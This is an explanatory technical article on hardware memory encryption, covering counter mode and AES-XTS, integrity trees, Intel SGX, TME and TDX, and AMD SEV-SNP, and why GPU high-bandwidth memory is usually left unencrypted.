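# Encrypting accelerator memory at full bandwidth: processor designs, GPU proposals and why most HBM stays in plaintext

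## What memory encryption protects and how its parts work

Inline memory encryption uses a chip's own hardware to encrypt data at every write to DRAM, the main memory outside the chip, and decrypt it at every read. Programs need no changes to run with it. Server processors from Intel and AMD have the feature. It keeps data secret from people who can physically reach the memory, such as a technician who clips a probe to the memory wires or a thief who pulls out the modules.

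Its main use is in confidential computing, where a customer runs work on a machine without trusting the machine's owner. For example, a hospital that rents a cloud server can run its software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor isolates this virtual machine from the cloud company's software and encrypts its memory. A hardware-isolated environment like this is called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

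Suppose the hospital's virtual machine also has a GPU and loads a language model onto it. While the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) wait in the server's main memory, the processor keeps them encrypted. They are also encrypted as they cross the link to the GPU, as *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes. The GPU then decrypts them and stores them, usually in plaintext, in its own faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for as long as the model runs. The designers may have left HBM unencrypted because encryption would add too much overhead at a GPU's speed, or because they had in mind an attacker who cannot reach HBM. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what each part of memory encryption does and what it needs from the memory.

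### The path of a read and a write

A processor core looks for data first in the caches, small fast memories on the chip that hold data in lines of typically 64 bytes. If even the last-level cache lacks the line, the memory controller (the part of the chip that drives the memory wires) sends the address to DRAM, which returns the line as ciphertext. The encryption engine, which sits in or next to the memory controller, decrypts the line, and the plaintext goes into the cache and on to the core.

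A write takes longer to reach the engine because the core changes only the copy in the cache. The changed line stays there until the cache needs the space and evicts it, so a program may overwrite a value a thousand times before it leaves the chip. The engine then encrypts the line once, and the controller sends the ciphertext to DRAM.

Intel (2026) places its encryption engine in the direct path to the external memory buses and leaves everything inside the chip, including caches, in plaintext. The design therefore treats everything on the chip as trusted. Rogers, Chhabra and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in *Using Address Independent Seed Encryption and Bonsai Merkle Trees*, where attackers can observe and change anything off the chip but nothing on it. Their design still sends addresses unencrypted, so an observer can learn which locations a program touches and in what order.

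A GPU's compute units are called streaming multiprocessors, and each has a private first-level cache. They share a second-level cache, behind which many memory controllers operate in parallel. In *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs*, Yuan, Yudha and colleagues simulated a GPU with 80 multiprocessors and 32 memory partitions, and they had to put a copy of the encryption hardware in each partition's controller.

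### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

*Counter-light Memory Encryption* points out that companies sell memory bus probes for testing and debugging, and that an attacker can use them to record and even modify values. A device placed between the processor and the memory module to do this is called an interposer.

If memory lacks confidentiality, an attacker can read passwords, patient records or model weights off the wires. If it has confidentiality but lacks integrity, the attacker can still change the data by overwriting a block with other bytes (spoofing) or by copying a valid block from one address to another (splicing). The program then computes on wrong data without warning.

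Memory has freshness if the processor detects when a block it reads is out of date. For example, a program might allow three guesses at a PIN and keep the number of remaining guesses in memory. An attacker can record the encrypted block while the number is 3, guess wrong three times, and write the recorded block back to the same address. Repeating this replay attack gives the attacker unlimited guesses without breaking a key or forging data, since the processor itself wrote every byte.

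### Two ways to encrypt a block

Both common methods are based on AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which uses a secret key to turn 16 bytes into 16 scrambled bytes. A 64-byte line therefore holds four AES blocks.

Counter mode never feeds the data to AES:

C = P XOR AES_K(address, counter)

The engine encrypts by computing C = P XOR AES_K(address, counter), where P is the plaintext, C the ciphertext and K the key. The AES output is called a pad. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same pad twice restores the original, so the engine decrypts by computing P = C XOR AES_K(address, counter). The address, together with the block's position in the line, gives each location a different pad, and the engine raises the counter at every write so that the pad also changes over time. The engine must never encrypt two plaintexts with the same pad,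 because the XOR of the two ciphertexts would equal the XOR of the two plaintexts, and anyone who had both ciphertexts and knew one plaintext could work out the other.

The counters are stored unencrypted in DRAM because they don't need to be secret. The chip keeps recently used ones in a metadata cache.

AES-XTS does without counters:

C = AES_K1(P XOR T) XOR T

T is a "tweak", which the engine derives by encrypting the address under a second key, K2, and adjusting the result for each 16-byte block in the line, so there is nothing extra to store or fetch. Intel notes in a white paper on its Total Memory Encryption that, because of the tweak, ciphertext moved to another address decrypts to garbage.

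The two formulas differ in when the engine can start work on a read. XTS decryption computes P = AES⁻¹_K1(C XOR T) XOR T. The engine can prepare T early, since T depends only on the address, but the main AES step must wait for DRAM to deliver C. In counter mode, the AES step takes the address and the counter. If the counter is in the metadata cache, both inputs are already on the chip when the cache miss occurs, so the engine can compute the pad while DRAM fetches the data. Once the data arrive, only the XOR remains, which takes a single clock cycle.

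Wang and colleagues measured the delay from memory encryption on an Intel server processor that uses XTS. In a test program that missed the cache every time and made one memory access at a time, each access took 10 nanoseconds longer with encryption on. Programs with irregular access patterns, whose data the processor cannot fetch in advance, ran at 91% of their normal speed on average.

Counter mode avoids this wait only while the counters are on the chip. Otherwise, the chip must fetch the counter from DRAM, which adds a memory access and delays the pad. When Wang and colleagues simulated one counter-mode design on irregular programs, the counter arrived after the data in 22% of cache misses.

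### Checksums and the integrity tree

Neither formula stops an attacker from altering ciphertext. In counter mode, flipping one bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of plaintext, so an attacker can change a chosen bit without being able to read it. Under XTS, the same flip scrambles the entire 16-byte block of plaintext.

The defence is a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that only a holder of the key can compute. The engine calculates it from the ciphertext and the address (and in counter mode the counter), stores it in DRAM, and recalculates it at every read. If the two values differ, the data has changed. Counter mode needs a stronger MAC because an attacker can flip exactly the plaintext bits they choose. Wang and colleagues give lengths of 56 or 64 bits for counter-mode designs, against 28 bits for Intel's XTS-based one. A blind guess at a 28-bit MAC succeeds about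 once in 268 million tries.

A correct MAC proves that the engine once wrote this block to this address, but not that the block is the latest one. The remedy is simple on a communication link, such as the one between processor and GPU that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. Both ends count messages, and the receiver decrypts with its own count, so a repeated message fails. DRAM cannot keep count in this way, so the processor would have to keep a separate count for every line. With one byte per 64-byte line, the counters for 64 GB of memory take up 1 GB, as much as the whole third-level cache that AMD lists for its 256-core EPYC 9996. The counters therefore go into DRAM, where the attacker can roll them back along with everything else.

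An integrity tree closes this gap. The engine groups the counters (in eights, in Intel's early TEE, SGX) and gives each group a parent counter and a MAC that covers the parent and its children. It then groups the parents in the same way, up to a single root that never leaves the chip. Every write raises the line's counter and one counter at each level above it. To restore an old counter without detection, an attacker would have to restore every counter above it, including the root, which can't be changed from outside the chip. With groups of eight, 64 GB of memory needs ten levels. In practice, the engine can stop checking at the first node it finds in the on-chip cache, because it has already verified that node.

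A tree can also protect XTS memory, but because XTS has no counters, the tree has to cover the MACs of all the data. Rogers and colleagues showed that in counter mode a tree over the counters is enough if each data MAC includes its counter. With one byte of counter per 64-byte line, the counters are a sixty-fourth the size of the data, and the tree is correspondingly smaller.

### One address, three writes

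The PIN example shows how the parts work together. It assumes that the number of remaining guesses is a single byte, which reaches DRAM as 3 when the user sets the PIN, as 3 again when a correct guess resets it, and as 0 after three wrong guesses. The values below are hexadecimal and the pads are invented. Real blocks have 16 bytes.

In counter mode, the line's counter is 7, 8 and 9 for the three writes, and the pads are 91, 4E and C5. The bus carries 92, 4D and C5. An observer sees three unrelated values and cannot tell that the first two writes stored the same number.

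XTS uses the same key and address for every write to a given location, so equal values written there give equal ciphertexts. If the bus carries D8, D8 and 27, an observer learns that the second write changed nothing and the third did, and will recognise D8 whenever it comes back. Intel calls the method a codebook because an attacker who can watch the ciphertext change can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block. The company therefore claims confidentiality only against adversaries who see the ciphertext once, such as those who read out memory after a reset.

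Now the attacker, locked out, puts back what the bus carried at the second write.

| Protection | What the attacker restores | Check | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTS alone | ciphertext | none | 3 |
| XTS with MAC | ciphertext and MAC | passes | 3 |
| Counter mode with MAC | ciphertext and MAC | MAC check fails | an error |
| Counter mode with MAC | ciphertext, MAC and counter | passes | 3 |
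| Counter mode with MAC and integrity tree | all of these, and every tree node in DRAM | fails against the root | an error |

In the third row, the engine recalculates the MAC with counter 9, but the old MAC was computed with counter 8. An attacker who also restores the old counter removes the mismatch, but has to wait until the current counter has left the metadata cache. Intel's table of security properties lists "No" for protection against physical replay, both for its XTS encryption alone and for the version with a MAC.

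Counter mode without a tree has a worse weakness. Suppose the attacker rolls back only the counter, from 9 to 8, just before the program's next write. The engine raises 8 to 9 and uses the pad C5 a second time. If the program now stores 5, the bus carries C0. The attacker XORs C0 with the recorded C5 and with the old value 0, which he can guess, and obtains 5. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, the known value comes from a memory page that the operating system has just filled with zeros. Counter mode without a tree therefore loses confidentiality as well as freshness. Under XTS, a replay feeds old data to the processor but reveals nothing new, so a designer who wants to drop the tree has a strong reason to drop the counters too.

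### DDR, GDDR and HBM

All three are DRAM and store bits in the same way. They differ in where they sit and how many wires connect them.

DDR memory, the main memory of servers, comes on modules that plug into slots on the circuit board. For the EPYC 9996, a current server processor, AMD lists 16 memory channels with a total bandwidth of 1,024 GB/s, or 1,638 GB/s with a faster type of module. The previous generation reached 614 GB/s, according to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*.

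GDDR, or graphics memory, comes as separate chips on the board around the GPU. The datasheet for NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) lists 96 GB of GDDR, a 512-bit interface and 1,597 GB/s of bandwidth, about as much bandwidth as the fastest server DDR now delivers.

HBM consists of stacks of DRAM chips inside the GPU's own package. NVIDIA describes its H100 as a GPU chip and 80 GB of HBM "on a single package". The distances are so short that a stack can have far more wires than a module on a board. The HBM4 standard provides 2,048 data bits and up to 2 TB/s per stack, according to its April 2025 announcement on Business Wire. NVIDIA now lists its Rubin GPU with 288 GB of HBM4 at 19.2 TB/s. NVIDIA's earlier figure was about 22 TB/s per GPU, based on the 1.6 PB/s for a rack of 72 reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera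 Rubin NVL72*. At 19.2 TB/s, Rubin has almost 19 times the memory bandwidth of the EPYC 9996 with ordinary modules and 12 times its bandwidth with faster modules.

The memory's location also affects who can reach its wires. An attacker can plug an interposer into a DDR slot, but HBM has no connector, so the attacker would have to open the package. Nertney and Mandakolathur list interposers on PCIe (the link between processor and GPU) and on DDR memory among the attacks that NVIDIA's confidential mode should withstand, but they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

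Encryption can slow any memory by adding latency, the time from a request to the arrival of the data, or by taking up bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second. A GPU tolerates latency well because each multiprocessor holds many groups of threads and switches to another group when one has to wait. If a request to HBM takes 500 nanoseconds, the GPU must keep 9.6 MB of requests in flight to sustain 19.2 TB/s. Another 10 nanoseconds for decryption raises this to 9.8 MB, or 2% more.

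Extra threads cannot make up for lost bandwidth. If every 64 bytes of data needed an 8-byte MAC sent over the same bus, MACs would make up a ninth of the traffic. On a Rubin GPU, that would be 2.1 TB/s, more than the entire memory bandwidth of the EPYC 9996.

The engine has a latency and a throughput, and a designer can raise the throughput by adding hardware. A pipelined AES unit accepts a new 16-byte block every clock cycle, even though each block takes many cycles to process. Yuan and colleagues put two such units in each of the simulated GPU's 32 partitions, enough to match its bandwidth of 868 GB/s.

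With the engines keeping pace, they tested counter mode with MACs and an integrity tree, and instructions per clock cycle fell by 65.9% on average. The set-up was pessimistic, with only 2 KB of cache per partition for each kind of metadata and no hardware to merge repeated requests for the same metadata. Even so, further tests indicated that the slowdown came mainly from metadata traffic. It remained when they set the delay of all cryptography to zero, but the GPU ran almost as fast as without protection when they gave it perfect metadata caches, so that counters, MACs and tree nodes caused no DRAM traffic. Direct encryption, which like XTS uses no counters, could outperform counter mode even with a delay of 160 cycles.

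## 2003 to 2016: encryption with replay protection, up to Intel SGX

In the early 2000s, several research groups designed processors that could run a program correctly on a machine whose owner might cheat. *Caches and Merkle Trees for Efficient Memory Authentication* (Gassend, Suh and colleagues, 2002) describes a typical use. Alice rents time on Bob's computer, and the processor signs the result to certify that it ran her program without interference. The certificate is worthless if Bob can change the program's data in DRAM during the run.

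XOM ("execute-only memory"), an early design, stored a checksum of each block and its address, which stops spoofing and splicing but not replay. Gassend and colleagues showed how an attacker could use this gap to read secret data without breaking the cipher. Their example is a loop that outputs one item of an array on each pass and keeps the pass count in memory. The attacker records the encrypted count and writes it back after every pass, so the loop never reaches its limit. It runs past the end of the array and outputs whatever the program has stored there.

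### Cached hash trees

Gassend and colleagues closed the gap with a hash tree, an integrity tree in which every node holds hashes of the nodes below it. A 64-byte line holds four 16-byte hashes, so each node covers four below it. *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Integrity Checking*, by Suh, Clarke and colleagues, gives the simulated machine's memory as 4 GB, which is 4¹³ lines. A processor that checked the whole path to the root therefore made 13 extra reads at every cache miss, and some programs ran ten times slower.

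The remedy was to keep tree nodes in the second-level cache along with the program's data and stop each check at the first node found there. The extra reads fell below one per miss in all nine benchmark programs, and most programs lost less than 25% of their speed. The largest loss was just under 50%, with a 256 KB cache. With a 4 MB cache, no program lost more than 20%.

Most of this loss came from tree nodes, which pushed program data out of the cache and took up bandwidth on the memory bus. Hashing caused little of it, because the processor kept working with new data while the check ran in the background. Only instructions that sign or encrypt had to wait for outstanding checks, because otherwise an attacker could obtain a valid signature on forged data.

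The same group then added encryption in *Efficient Memory Integrity Verification and Encryption for Secure Processors* (Suh, Clarke and colleagues, 2003), which compared counter mode with a direct method that can start decrypting only when the data arrive. The direct method slowed programs by 13% on average and counter mode by 8%, even though the simulated processor fetched every counter from DRAM. Replay protection already slowed programs more than encryption did, with the cached hash tree causing a 22% slowdown without any encryption and 31% when combined with the direct method.

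Suh and colleagues also tried postponing the check until the end of a run. Their processor keeps two running hashes, one of everything it writes to memory and one of everything it reads, with a time stamp for each entry. At the end, it reads all the memory in use once more, and the two hashes match only if memory always returned the latest value. With counter-mode encryption, this reduced performance by 10% on average. The scheme suits Alice, who needs only a signature at the end, but a server that answers requests all day would send out many answers before the check detected any tampering.

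### Split counters and smaller trees

Counter mode introduced the problem of how large to make the counters. Rogers and colleagues note that a single 32-bit counter for all of memory runs out within minutes, after which the processor has to re-encrypt everything under a new key. A 64-bit counter lasts long enough, but storing one for each 64-byte line takes space equal to 12.5% of the data, and few counters fit in a metadata cache.

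Yan, Englender and colleagues solved this in 2006 with split counters. Each 4 KB page has one 64-bit major counter, and each of its 64 lines has a 7-bit minor counter. To encrypt a line, the engine joins its minor counter to the page's major counter and uses the result as the line's full counter. A page's counters take 64 + 64 × 7 = 512 bits, or one 64-byte line, so counter storage falls to 1.6% of the data size and one fetch retrieves all the counters for a page.

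A 7-bit counter overflows after 128 writes. The engine then raises the major counter by one and resets all 64 minor counters to zero. This changes the pad for every line in the page, so the engine must read, re-encrypt and write back all 64 lines, but not the rest of memory.

Yan and colleagues combined split counters with Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), a standard method that adds a MAC to counter-mode encryption. Other designs computed their MACs with hash functions such as SHA-1, which need many clock cycles after the data arrive. In GCM, the engine instead multiplies the data by a secret value, using arithmetic that is simple to implement in hardware, and XORs the result with an AES pad that it prepared while waiting for DRAM. Yan and colleagues reported an average slowdown of 5% for encryption and authentication together, but Rogers and colleagues point out that the slowdown approached 20%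 for memory-intensive programs.

In 2007, Rogers and colleagues shrank the tree by building it over the counters alone, a design they called the Bonsai Merkle Tree. This is enough to detect replay because each data MAC includes its line's counter.

Averaged over 21 benchmark programs, the slowdown for encryption and integrity together fell from 12.1% with a standard tree to 1.8% with a smaller one. Encryption alone caused a 1.6% slowdown. Nodes of the standard tree took up 32% of the second-level cache, compared with 2% for the smaller tree. Metadata took up 21.5% of memory, down from 33.5% in a design with 64-bit counters and a standard tree. Nearly all of the remaining metadata was data MACs, which were long at 128 bits each.

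The slowdown was low partly because the benchmarks, when run without protection, kept the memory bus busy only 14% of the time on average, which left plenty of bandwidth for metadata. For memory-intensive programs, Lehman, Hilton and Lee (2016) reported in *PoisonIvy* that encryption and integrity trees added a 40% performance overhead. They halved it by letting the processor safely use data before its integrity check had finished.

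### The SGX memory encryption engine

These designs existed mainly in simulators. In *Memory Encryption*, a survey written before Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Henson and Taylor found that manufacturers had not built them into commodity processors. Intel did so with SGX, in its Skylake generation of Core processors. According to *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors* (2016), no widely deployed general-purpose processor had offered such protection before.

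SGX lets a program run its sensitive part in an enclave, a TEE that even the operating system cannot inspect. The processor hashes the code as it loads the enclave and can later prove to a remote user which code is running. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, explains why this proof depends on replay protection. An attacker could load a forged enclave, record its encrypted memory and MACs, then load the genuine enclave and overwrite its memory and MACs with the recording. Without a freshness check, the recorded data would pass the MAC check, and the processor would attest that the genuine code was running when it was actually running the forged code.

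The engine extends the memory controller and handles only a reserved region of DRAM, whose size is fixed at boot and is 128 MB by default. Every 64-byte line in the region has a 56-bit counter, which Gueron calls a version. The engine encrypts in counter mode with 128-bit AES keys. The AES input is a run of zeros followed by the 34-bit line address, a 2-bit number for the block within the line, and the version.

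The MAC is also 56 bits long:

MAC = lowest 56 bits of (D0·K0 XOR D1·K1 XOR … XOR D7·K7 XOR AES_K(address, version))

D0 to D7 are the eight 64-bit words of the encrypted line, K0 to K7 are eight secret numbers, and the dot stands for multiplication in a finite field, the same kind of arithmetic as in GCM. The AES key here is separate from the encryption key.

Scarce chip area shaped many details of the design. MACs are 56 bits long instead of 64 so that they can share a data path with the counters. The counters step through their values in a scrambled order because that takes a smaller circuit than an adder. A single multiplier handles all the MACs and needs ten operations per line. At one operation per cycle and 3.2 GHz, the highest clock rate Gueron considers, it can process about 20 GB/s, less than the 32 GB/s he gives for the memory controller.

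The integrity tree follows the Bonsai principle and covers only the versions. Eight 56-bit counters and one 56-bit MAC take 504 bits, so they fit in one line, and each node of the tree has eight children. The top level is 384 counters in a 4 KB memory on the chip.

At these widths, one version per line takes 7 bytes for every 64, or 10.9%, and the data MAC takes the same again, for a total of 21.9%. *Reducing the Overhead of Authenticated Memory Encryption* (Yitbarek and Austin, 2018) gives the same total, rounded to 22%. In the actual layout, each field takes up a full 8 bytes, so the versions and MACs need 24 MB, or 25% of the 96 MB of data. Programs can use that 96 MB, which is three quarters of the region. The upper levels of the tree in DRAM add only 1.7 MB, because each is an eighth the size of the one below. Most of the remaining 6 MB is gaps that simplify address calculations.

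### One read, six memory accesses

Suppose a program reads data line 1,000,000 of the protected region, counting from zero, and the metadata cache holds none of the lines needed to check it. At each level, the engine divides the line number by eight to find the metadata line it needs.

| DRAM access | Line | Contents | Size of this level | What the engine checks it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data line 1,000,000 | the encrypted data | 96 MB | its MAC and version |
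| 2 | MAC line 125,000 | MACs of eight data lines | 12 MB | covered by the data check |
| 3 | Version line 125,000 | versions of eight data lines | 12 MB | a counter in level 0 |
| 4 | Level 0, line 15,625 | counters for eight version lines | 1.5 MB | a counter in level 1 |
| 5 | Level 1, line 1,953 | counters for eight level 0 lines | 192 KB | a counter in level 2 |
| 6 | Level 2, line 244 | counters for eight level 1 lines | 24 KB | counter 244 on the chip |

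The bus carried 384 bytes to deliver the 64 that the program requested. The engine can calculate all six addresses from the address of the data, so it can overlap the accesses. The read therefore need not take six times as long, but it still uses six times the bandwidth.

A metadata cache shortens the walk. If the cache already holds the version line, the engine fetches only the data and the MAC. The cache stores versions and tree counters but no data MACs, so even with a perfect hit rate, a protected read needs two memory accesses, twice as many as an ordinary read.

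Writes require more accesses because the engine also updates counters and MACs all the way up the tree, after verifying their old values. Without this check, an attacker could replace a neighbouring line's counter in the same group with an old one just before the write, and the engine would compute a new valid MAC over it.

If any check fails, the engine discards the data before they reach the cache and locks the memory controller. The machine hangs until someone restarts it, and the engine then generates new keys. An attacker who guesses at a MAC therefore gets one try per restart. Even with an unrealistically fast restart of one millisecond, Gueron estimates that a successful forgery would take about two million years. He also estimates that using up a 56-bit counter's values would take about eight years of continuous writing.

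Gueron measured the slowdown by running a Go-playing program from a standard benchmark suite inside and outside an enclave, with ten different inputs. The program ran 2.2% to 14% slower inside the enclave, and 5.5% slower on average. He chose a program that fitted entirely in the protected region and rarely entered or left the enclave, to isolate the slowdown caused by the encryption engine. The result is good evidence of that slowdown for one program with moderate memory use, but little evidence for programs with large data.

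### Why the protected region stayed small

An enclave that needs more than 96 MB doesn't fit in the region all at once, so the operating system moves 4 KB pages out to ordinary DRAM and back. The processor encrypts each page on the way out and decrypts and checks it on the way in. A program with 1 GB of data can keep less than a tenth of it in the region at any time. If it reads single values at random, most reads force the system to bring in a whole page and evict another, and Gueron's 5.5% doesn't include this paging overhead.

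Enlarging the protected region makes the tree taller. With groups of eight and a 4 KB root, 16 GB needs three more levels in DRAM than 96 MB, so a read that misses the metadata cache at every level takes nine accesses instead of six.

Those misses also become more frequent, as Saileshwar, Nair and colleagues explain in *Morphable Counters*. For 16 GB of memory, an SGX-style design has 2 GB of counters and a 292 MB tree above them. The metadata cache in their simulations holds 128 KB, or 2,048 lines. Even if it held only counters, eight to a line, it would cover just 1 MB of data. A program that accesses several gigabytes at random would almost never find the counter it needs in the cache. Intel later offered much larger enclaves on its server processors, but without the tree.

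A flatter tree needs more counters in each line. To fit more in, Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian's VAULT (2018) uses split counters in the tree as well as for the data, in groups of 16 to 64. Saileshwar and colleagues started from a baseline of 64 throughout and tried to reach 128.

With 128 ordinary split counters in a line, each minor counter has only 3 bits and can overflow after eight writes. Each overflow requires 128 reads and 128 writes. In simulation, programs ran 28% slower than the baseline with this design, although the tree was smaller.

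Saileshwar and colleagues found that most overflows happen when a program uses either less than a quarter of the counters in a line or all of them about equally. Their morphable counters change format to suit each pattern. When 64 or fewer counters are in use, the line stores a 128-bit map of the nonzero counters and divides another 256 bits among them, so 16 active counters get 16 bits each.

When more counters are in use, each gets 3 bits and the engine avoids overflows by moving the base. Suppose the major counter is 100 and the minor counters are 5, 6 and 7. The last one is at its maximum and has to increase. An ordinary split-counter design would reset all the minor counters and re-encrypt the data. The new design raises the base to 105 and lowers the minor counters to 0, 1 and 2. The sums are still 105, 106 and 107, so no data needs re-encryption, and the last counter can now increase.

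The table compares the designs for 16 GB of memory, with levels counted up to a single line at the top.

| Design | Counters for the data | Tree | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, groups of 8 | 2 GB | 292 MB | 9 |
| VAULT | 256 MB | 8.5 MB | 6 |
| Split counters, groups of 64 | 256 MB | 4 MB | 4 |
| Morphable counters, groups of 128 | 128 MB | 1 MB | 3 |

With the flatter tree, programs ran on average 6.3% faster than with groups of 64 and 13.5% faster than with VAULT. The tests used memory-intensive programs, which ran about 40% faster without protection than with groups of 64, so the flatter tree recovered roughly a sixth of that difference.

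The simulations also assumed that MACs needed no extra accesses, because they were stored in the error-correction chip on server memory modules and transferred with the data. With MACs stored separately, as in SGX, both the baseline and the new design were 29% slower. Even without accesses for MACs, morphable counters needed about 0.5 extra accesses per data access, against 0.6 for the baseline. On a full memory bus, morphable counters would leave only two thirds of the bandwidth for data.

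## 2016 to 2024: server processors encrypt all memory without replay protection

SGX could protect 96 MB of program data at a time. Cloud customers wanted to protect whole applications and virtual machines, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes. From 2016 on, AMD and Intel met this demand with encryption that can cover all of a server's DRAM but has no counters or integrity tree.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel's engineers gave up the tree. They considered two ways to extend it. One was to keep more counters on the chip, but the protected region grows only in proportion, so covering 512 GB with the original number of levels would take 16 MB of on-chip counters instead of 4 KB. The other was to add levels to the tree in DRAM. At 512 GB, a read that misses the metadata cache throughout would then take ten memory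 accesses instead of six, and the versions and MACs would fill another 128 GB. Johnson and colleagues expected caching to recover only some of the lost speed. Without the tree, the only remaining slowdown was a small encryption delay at each memory access.

### AMD SME and SEV

AMD's designs never had an integrity tree. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) describes the first of them, Secure Memory Encryption (SME). Each memory controller contains an AES engine that uses a 128-bit key and a tweak derived from the physical address. A small security processor on the same chip generates a new random key at each reset, and software on the main cores cannot read it. The operating system selects which 4 KB pages to encrypt by setting one bit of the page's address, called the C-bit. A variant called Transparent SME encrypts all memory regardless of this bit, so the operating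 system needs no changes.

SME protects the contents of a stolen memory module. It does nothing against malicious software on the machine, because all software reads memory through the same engine and key.

Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which AMD introduced in 2016, gives each virtual machine its own key. The hardware tags the virtual machine's data on the chip with a number, which the memory controller uses to select the key. If the hypervisor (the cloud company's software that runs the virtual machines) reads a private page, it gets ciphertext. The virtual machine sets the C-bit itself and leaves some pages shared, for example to exchange network data with the hypervisor. In 2017, AMD added SEV-ES, which also encrypts the processor registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor.

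The cipher has since become stronger. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), EPYC's Milan generation uses AES-128 in XEX mode, on which XTS is based, and later generations use AES-256-XTS. None of these generations stores a MAC.

SEV and SEV-ES keep the hypervisor from reading private memory but not from writing to it. A malicious hypervisor can overwrite a page with an older copy, or change the page tables so that an address in the virtual machine maps to a different page. AMD (2020) says that both versions assume a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor.

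### SEV-SNP and the Reverse Map Table

The next version, SEV-SNP, treats the hypervisor as an attacker. AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates it to the third EPYC generation in 2021. SEV-SNP guarantees that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception.

The guarantee comes from the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of DRAM. For 1 TB of memory, the table takes 4 GB, or 0.4%. Each entry records the page's owner, the address at which the owner should see the page, and whether the owner has accepted it. The processor checks the table when it translates an address and caches the result with the translation, so most memory accesses need no lookup.

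If the hypervisor tries to overwrite a page that belongs to a virtual machine, the processor blocks the write because the table lists a different owner. The hypervisor might instead redirect the virtual machine's address to another page. It must first assign that page to the virtual machine with a special instruction, which always marks the page as not yet accepted, and only the virtual machine can accept it. When the virtual machine next uses the address, it gets an exception even though it had already accepted a page there, and it should then shut down. If it accepted the new page instead, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will.

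The table only controls access. Its entries don't depend on a page's contents, so once an access passes the check, the processor decrypts whatever DRAM returns.

The table also doesn't stop the hypervisor from reading ciphertext. Equal values at the same address give equal ciphertexts, so the hypervisor can look for patterns without any special equipment. AMD considered this access harmless because the memory is encrypted. Asad and colleagues report that current processors, unlike older ones, have an option called ciphertext hiding that keeps the hypervisor from seeing the ciphertext.

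### Intel TME and SGX without the tree

Intel published its first specification for Total Memory Encryption (TME) in December 2017, and the feature is available from the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors. TME encrypts all memory with a single key, using 128-bit or 256-bit AES-XTS. The chip derives the key from a secret fused into it at the factory and a value that changes at every restart.

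Multi-key TME can encrypt different pages with different keys. The hypervisor writes a key number into the upper bits of a page's physical address, and the encryption engine looks up the key in an internal table that software cannot read. The current specification (Intel, 2026) allows up to 15 bits for the key number, enough for 32,767 keys besides the default one. Because the hypervisor assigns the numbers, it can use any virtual machine's key, so multi-key TME alone doesn't protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor.

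The same Xeon generation moved SGX from its tree-based engine to AES-XTS. According to an Intel support note, this allowed up to 512 GB of enclave memory per processor, more than 5,000 times the original 96 MB. All enclaves share one key, and access checks inside the chip keep them apart, as they did in the original design.

Removing the tree also exposed enclaves to a software attack. A server's memory can be misconfigured so that two addresses lead to the same DRAM location, a fault called aliasing. Software could then write to an enclave's memory through the second address, which the access checks don't treat as protected. The old engine would have detected the change at the next read, but AES-XTS alone would not.

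Johnson and colleagues describe two replacements. The first uses one of the extra bits that server memory stores with each line for error correction to record whether the last write came from an enclave. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has written, the processor returns a fixed value and disables SGX. The bit cannot detect aliases between two addresses inside the protected region, so the second replacement is a check for these by trusted firmware at startup.

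Intel kept replay protection on the link between two processors in the same server, where it needs no integrity tree. If a program on one processor uses enclave memory attached to the other, the data crossing this link are encrypted in counter mode and carry an integrity check.

### TDX and its two integrity modes

Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) let Intel processors protect virtual machines from the hypervisor. Intel first added TDX to a few fourth-generation Xeon models, according to a review by Google (2023). Intel's TDX module, a program that runs in a protected processor mode, manages the private virtual machines, called trust domains. It gives each one its own key in the multi-key TME engine. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but the hardware prevents it from using the key numbers reserved for trust domains.

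Every 64-byte line has an ownership bit. The hardware sets the bit when a trust domain or the TDX module writes the line and clears it when other software does. If the hypervisor reads a private line, it gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. It can still overwrite the line, but this clears the bit, so the processor detects the mismatch at the trust domain's next read and returns a fixed pattern marked as "poisoned", or unusable.

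Intel calls protection by this bit alone "logical integrity". In the other mode, cryptographic integrity, the engine also stores a MAC with each line. It computes the MAC from the ciphertext, the encrypted address and the ownership bit, using a keyed SHA-3 hash. Intel gives the MAC's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. The MAC is stored in the error-correction bits, so checking it takes no extra memory access.

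The MAC detects some changes that no software wrote directly. In a Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads certain rows of DRAM so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The ownership bit may remain correct, but the MAC no longer matches.

TDX also relies on its module having no serious bugs. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues found a flaw that let the hypervisor take complete control of a trust domain (*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, 2026). Intel has fixed the flaw.

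### Replay by software and replay on the bus

Claims that SEV-SNP and TDX prevent replay are true only for software attacks. For example, Asad and colleagues list SEV-SNP in a table as protecting against memory replay, but elsewhere they exclude attacks on the memory bus.

To reset the PIN counter, a malicious hypervisor would record the memory line that holds it while three guesses remain, then restore that line after three wrong guesses. Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor may be able to copy the ciphertext, but the processor blocks the write. Under TDX, it cannot copy the ciphertext, and anything it writes clears the ownership bit.

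An attacker with an interposer between the processor and the memory module can record the whole line, including the error-correction bits, and later return this recording in place of the current line. No software has written to the page, so its entry in the Reverse Map Table is unchanged and the access check passes. Under TDX, the recorded ownership bit is correct and the recorded MAC matches. The program reads 3 and allows more guesses.

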